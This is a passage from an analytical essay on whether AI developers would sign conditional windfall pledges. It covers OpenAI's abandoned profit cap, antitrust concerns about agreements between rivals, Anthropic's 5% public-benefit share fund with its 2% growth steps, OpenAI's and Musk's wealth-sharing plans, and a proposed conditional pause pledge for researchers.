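| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
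| $1 trillion | nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the stake is worth more than the cap until the company's value reaches about $1.35 trillion. Above that, the public loses most of what it would have received under the cap, although in the bottom row the warrant would restore some of this. But the shares are useful before any windfall arrives. Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to health research and protection against AI risks.

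The attorneys general of Delaware and California had some influence on OpenAI's recapitalization, but neither saved the cap. OpenAI had originally planned to end the nonprofit's control and changed its mind after talks with them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a review that lasted over a year. Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* reports that Delaware's attorney general checked that the nonprofit would keep control and be treated fairly.

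OpenAI changed its terms before it had won the race, when it needed more capital. Investors could withhold that capital, but the public, which stood to receive the money above the cap, had no vote. A pledge needs to be harder to amend. Changes could require the consent of every signatory and of trustees who have no role in any of the companies. After OpenAI's restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, though one was due to leave that board within a year.

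### Agreements between rivals

Altman gave competition as the reason for dropping the cap. In a letter to staff published by OpenAI (2025), he wrote that it "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) He thought OpenAI needed a normal structure now that it had many strong competitors. A conditional pledge addresses this objection by binding rivals too. But it requires rivals to make an agreement about their profits, which could bring the pledge under competition law.

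In the 1960s and 1970s, leading American firms in an informal "5 percent club" each donated 5% of their pre-tax earnings. O'Keefe and colleagues note that cooperation between competitors can attract antitrust scrutiny, though the Federal Trade Commission has accepted that joint social projects can be valuable without harming competition. An agreement that covers only what companies do with profits after earning them should be among the easier ones to defend, because each signatory would still set its own prices and build its own products.

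The risk grows if the pledge does more than that. Rivals could use the negotiations to exchange plans or agree on release dates, and a sliding scale based on the size of the lead would require them to share information about their capabilities. Signatories might also agree not to do business with developers that refuse to sign. A trust that held large stakes in several competing developers could also raise concerns, which is one reason to give it non-voting shares.

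A pledge strong enough to make the race much safer works by making developers less eager to beat one another, which makes it harder to defend. A regulator could call it an agreement to compete less, even if its purpose was to prevent a disaster. The low rates O'Keefe and colleagues proposed would be easier to defend.

Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI didn't need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) also reports his promise to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already committed his company to giving that access, whatever its rivals did. But he wanted the developers to coordinate, with the government's help, on limiting the pace of AI progress.

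A conditional pledge is closer to Amodei's second proposal, because no company can bring it into force alone. Developers may not need an exemption for it, but they should consult the competition authorities before they sign. They could also negotiate through a neutral agent who keeps each company's commercial plans from the others. If the authorities objected only to the strongest version, the developers could still sign a weaker one and transfer shares individually.

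## How to check the model against what developers have pledged

No AI developer is known to have signed a conditional windfall pledge by December 2026. Several had promised or proposed to give away some of their wealth, but none made this depend on what rivals gave. Around the same time, many people at these companies said that no developer could realistically slow down unless the others did too. A useful model should explain why they wanted a condition for slowing down but not for giving away wealth.

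### Anthropic's fund

The most detailed pledge is Anthropic's, made on 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began trading. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people, but it can't use its shares for lobbying or political giving.

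At the closing price on the first day of trading, 5% of Anthropic was worth about $85 billion, more than the higher of the earlier estimates of what signing a windfall pledge would cost the company ($67 billion). The fund also doesn't depend on a windfall.

Anthropic counts some older promises towards the same goal. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that the co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. About half the employees take part in a programme that matches the shares they pledge. Anthropic puts the total, including the new fund, at roughly 20% of its shares.

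On 21 October the fund still needed stockholders' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), and it is unclear whether they have since given it. If the question went to an ordinary vote after the listing, the co-founders could probably pass it by themselves, because they jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the general vote (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

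Anthropic would own the fund outright, so the shares would stay under the company's control until the fund sold them or gave them away. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted an independent trust that could sue the company. Anthropic has some protection against a board that puts shareholders first, because a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors, and Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes its trustees as financially disinterested. But Mowshowitz concluded from the same filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Larks's objection that executives may value the power to direct donations therefore applies to this fund too.

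### What the 2% steps add up to

The size of the fund after a period of growth depends on how one counts the 50% rises. If each rise is half of the original baseline, the steps fall at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times the baseline. If each is half of the level reached at the previous step, they fall at 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 times. The table assumes that the board adds every step it can.

| Company's value | Fund's stake if steps are counted from the baseline | Fund's stake if steps compound |
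|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the baseline | 7% | 7% |
| 2 times | 9% | 7% |
| 5 times | 21% | 11% |
| 10 times | 41% | 15% |
| 25 times | 101% | 19% |

Anthropic's wording favours counting from the baseline, because a "set baseline" doesn't move. But the last row shows that this method can't continue indefinitely. The other shareholders' part of the company would be worth most at about 12 times the baseline. Further growth would make them poorer, and at 25 times the baseline they would have nothing left. Compounding makes more commercial sense, and the board could reach a similar result while counting from the baseline by declining to add steps. For anyone relying on the fund, only the 5% is promised, and the board decides whether to add more.

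The baseline matters even without further growth. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), an article from a machine-run news site, points out that Anthropic hasn't specified the baseline, and gives the company's last private valuation as $965 billion. If that is the baseline, the company's value of about $1.7 trillion after its first day of trading was already high enough for one extra step, worth $34 billion, but no step was due if the baseline is the value at listing. The type of trigger has also caused confusion. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) refers to revenue targets, whereas Anthropic's text refers to the company's value.

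Each step also transfers 2% of the whole company at once, so the other shareholders are slightly better off just below a step than just above it. O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule avoids such jumps.

### OpenAI's and Musk's plans

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, compare Anthropic's plan with two others that would put different people in charge of the money. Altman has floated giving the US government 5% of OpenAI through a sovereign wealth fund. OpenAI's proposed Public Wealth Fund would resemble Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth, and could distribute returns from the whole AI industry to Americans. The plan is preliminary and would probably need approval from Congress.

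When Anthropic announced its fund, Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the company should give shares directly to the public instead. The next day he promised every American child a share of SpaceX in 2027, a gift worth $10.5 billion at the time. He called it the "first of many" but didn't explain how it would work. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, and her husband had already pledged in July to give about $320 million of shares to two million children through tax-advantaged investment accounts.

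| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise or proposal | 5% of shares, possibly more | 5% of the company | One SpaceX share for every American child |
| What has to happen first | Stockholder approval, and growth for any extra steps | Probably an act of Congress | Nothing specified |
| Who would control the money | A fund that Anthropic owns | The US government | The children or their families |
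| Condition about rivals | None | None announced | None |

OpenAI's plan comes closest to involving rivals, because the fund is meant to share the whole industry's returns. If Congress required every developer to contribute, none could free-ride, but the contribution would be a tax rather than a pledge.

Critics doubt that any of these plans is definite enough to count as a commitment. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) wrote in *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* that the companies hadn't settled how their plans would work, how transparent they would be or who would choose the beneficiaries. VandeHei and Allen add that Musk has a history of spectacular promises that came to nothing. He also signed the Giving Pledge, a voluntary promise by billionaires to give away most of their fortunes.

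The criticism fits some plans better than others. OpenAI's is still only an idea. Musk named an amount and a year, so the public will at least know if he misses the deadline. Anthropic specified a percentage and a legal form, which makes the first 5% easy to check, but its promise doesn't appear to give any outsider a right to sue. All three are weak evidence about binding pledges, because a company that can quietly change its mind has less need to know beforehand what its rivals will do. Even OpenAI's profit cap, which had firmer terms than any of these plans, lasted only six years.

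### Slowing down only if others do

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies in July, instead asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Its stated reason is that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

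Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the same problem the farms faced when their flood bank could be any height. An assurance contract can solve it, but the employees' statement isn't one, because its signatories didn't promise to do anything. Companies also can't check one another's promises until the tools the signatories asked for exist.

Amodei's September essay ranked measures governments might agree on, from easiest to hardest. ABC News reports that he considered a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compared such a limit to Cold War caps on missiles. In *We Must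 Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed legislation requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. A law would bind every developer in its jurisdiction, so none would have to wait for the others to sign.

Some of Amodei's pledges depend on rivals, but he promised outside evaluators access, including offices, badges and company laptops, without that condition. Altman said OpenAI would follow. Evaluators can learn about one company's risks even if every other company keeps them out, and their presence needn't slow that company's research much. Mowshowitz found the same distinction between evaluator access and other limits in Anthropic's filing.

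AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks developers' safety commitments, had recommended something close to this. It advised developers to take good actions and announce them. If an action would be costly and ineffective for one company alone, that company should promise to take it once it is assured that all the others will, and explain what would give it that assurance.

### A conditional pledge for researchers

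The closest thing to such a promise in 2026 was a proposal for individual researchers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposed a pledge under which each signatory would stop work on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees of every leading developer signed. It suggested OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek as the leading developers. It left N and K open and suggested surveying researchers on what terms they would accept.

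The pledge is fragile because it takes effect only if the staff of every listed company reach N signatures. Suppose the staff of each of the five American developers had a 90% chance of doing so, and the staff of each of the two Chinese developers had a 30% chance. If these chances were independent, the pledge would take effect 59% of the time with only the American companies on the list, but 5% of the time with all seven. The proposal acknowledges that Chinese researchers may face government scrutiny, and raises the question of whether Western researchers would sign without them.

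Even willing researchers would risk losing their jobs, and those in the United States on employer-sponsored visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. A website would therefore keep signatories' names secret unless the pledge took effect. It would publish the number of signatures at each company without naming the company. Unlike the sealed process described earlier, this would let researchers see when the pledge was close to taking effect and prepare to stop work. But those who had signed without much commitment could also see this and withdraw, since the proposal lets people revoke their signatures if their circumstances change.

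A commenter on the proposal thought that the developers they trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need xAI's researchers to join. By that estimate, a long pause has a production threshold as well as a contract threshold, because a developer that kept working would catch up and take the lead. A pause of a month or two might achieve something even if some trailing developers didn't join. The commenter also doubted whether stopping researchers would slow progress much if progress depends mainly on resources such as computing power.

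The proposal's author couldn't lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted it. The proposal is evidence that someone concerned about the race thought of a conditional contract, but not that researchers would sign one.

### Why the promises to give have no condition

One explanation for the difference between the promises to give and the calls to slow down is that giving isn't a threshold good. A donation of $85 billion can do as much for displaced workers even if OpenAI gives nothing, whereas a developer that pauses alone may simply lose its lead.

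But it doesn't explain why a company would give anything. Without a threshold, a developer that cares only a little about the causes would rather leave the giving to others. In the earlier race model, a developer can value donations enough to sign without a condition, so we can use that model to calculate how much a leader would have to value them to sign if its rival refused. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader gains by signing alone only if its donation enmity is at most one-third, which means it values a donated windfall at least two-thirds as highly as one it keeps.

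Making the race safer can hardly be the leader's main motive for such a small gift. When the leader alone pledges 5%, its safety rises only from 0.40 to 0.41, even at a donation enmity of 0.2. Anthropic's leaders probably either care about the causes themselves or expect some other benefit.

That benefit could be a better reputation. Rao discusses Anthropic's pledge in the context of increasingly negative public reactions to AI and the company's preparations for a record-breaking listing. Musk's response also fits. If he had seen the donations as a public good that Anthropic was now providing, he could have given less, but he announced his own gift the next day. A condition would undermine a pledge made for reputation, because the company would have to wait for its rivals and then share the credit.

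However, $85 billion is a lot to pay for goodwill, at more than eleven times Anthropic's adjusted annual operating profit. The price is lower if the fund is slow to spend its shares, which its terms allow. The co-founders' 80% pledge is harder to explain as a way to buy goodwill. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying they made it when they founded the company, long before it had a listing to promote. Even then, a promise to give might have helped the start-up recruit.

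Developers' pledges may also lack a condition because nobody has offered developers a conditional contract. Bova and colleagues described one in 2021, but only as a model. Someone would still have to draft the terms, take them to each developer and clear them with the competition authorities. Yet developers' leaders argued without such a contract that slowing down should depend on others, and they could have said the same about giving. The lack of an offer is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the missing condition.

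Whether rivals match a gift may matter more when the gift is larger. A developer can give away 5% of its shares without falling far behind its rivals, so it has little reason to ask them to do the same. A pledge of half the windfall would be a much larger sacrifice, and some developers might make it only if their rivals did. The promises made in 2026 are therefore poor evidence of whether developers would sign a conditional pledge large enough to make the race safer.

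### Evidence that would settle it

The most direct test is to offer the contract. A sponsor could invite developers to pledge 10% of any windfall on top of what they have already promised, binding only if four of five sign. If they accepted, the lack of such an offer would have been an obstacle. If they refused but went on giving alone, that would suggest they don't think giving requires rivals to join.

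The sponsor could test whether developers are motivated by reputation by varying the publicity. If they showed interest when they could announce their signatures but lost it when the process was sealed, they probably wanted the credit. The researchers' pledge would similarly give its signatories no personal credit unless it took effect.

The timing of a pledge would also help show its motive. OpenAI has put off its listing beyond 2026. If it turned its 5% idea into a firm promise just before listing, as Anthropic did, that would suggest a concern for reputation. A promise made when no listing was near would be better evidence that its leaders care about the causes.

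What Anthropic does with its fund may be the most informative evidence. The board doesn't have to add any of the 2% steps, and few people will be watching when the company's value passes the next one. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test comes when public benefit becomes costly. If the board adds the steps even then, and the fund spends the money, reputation alone becomes a less likely explanation for the pledge. If not, the critics will have been right to discount the promise, but a sponsor still won't know whether Anthropic would have signed a contract that also bound its rivals.
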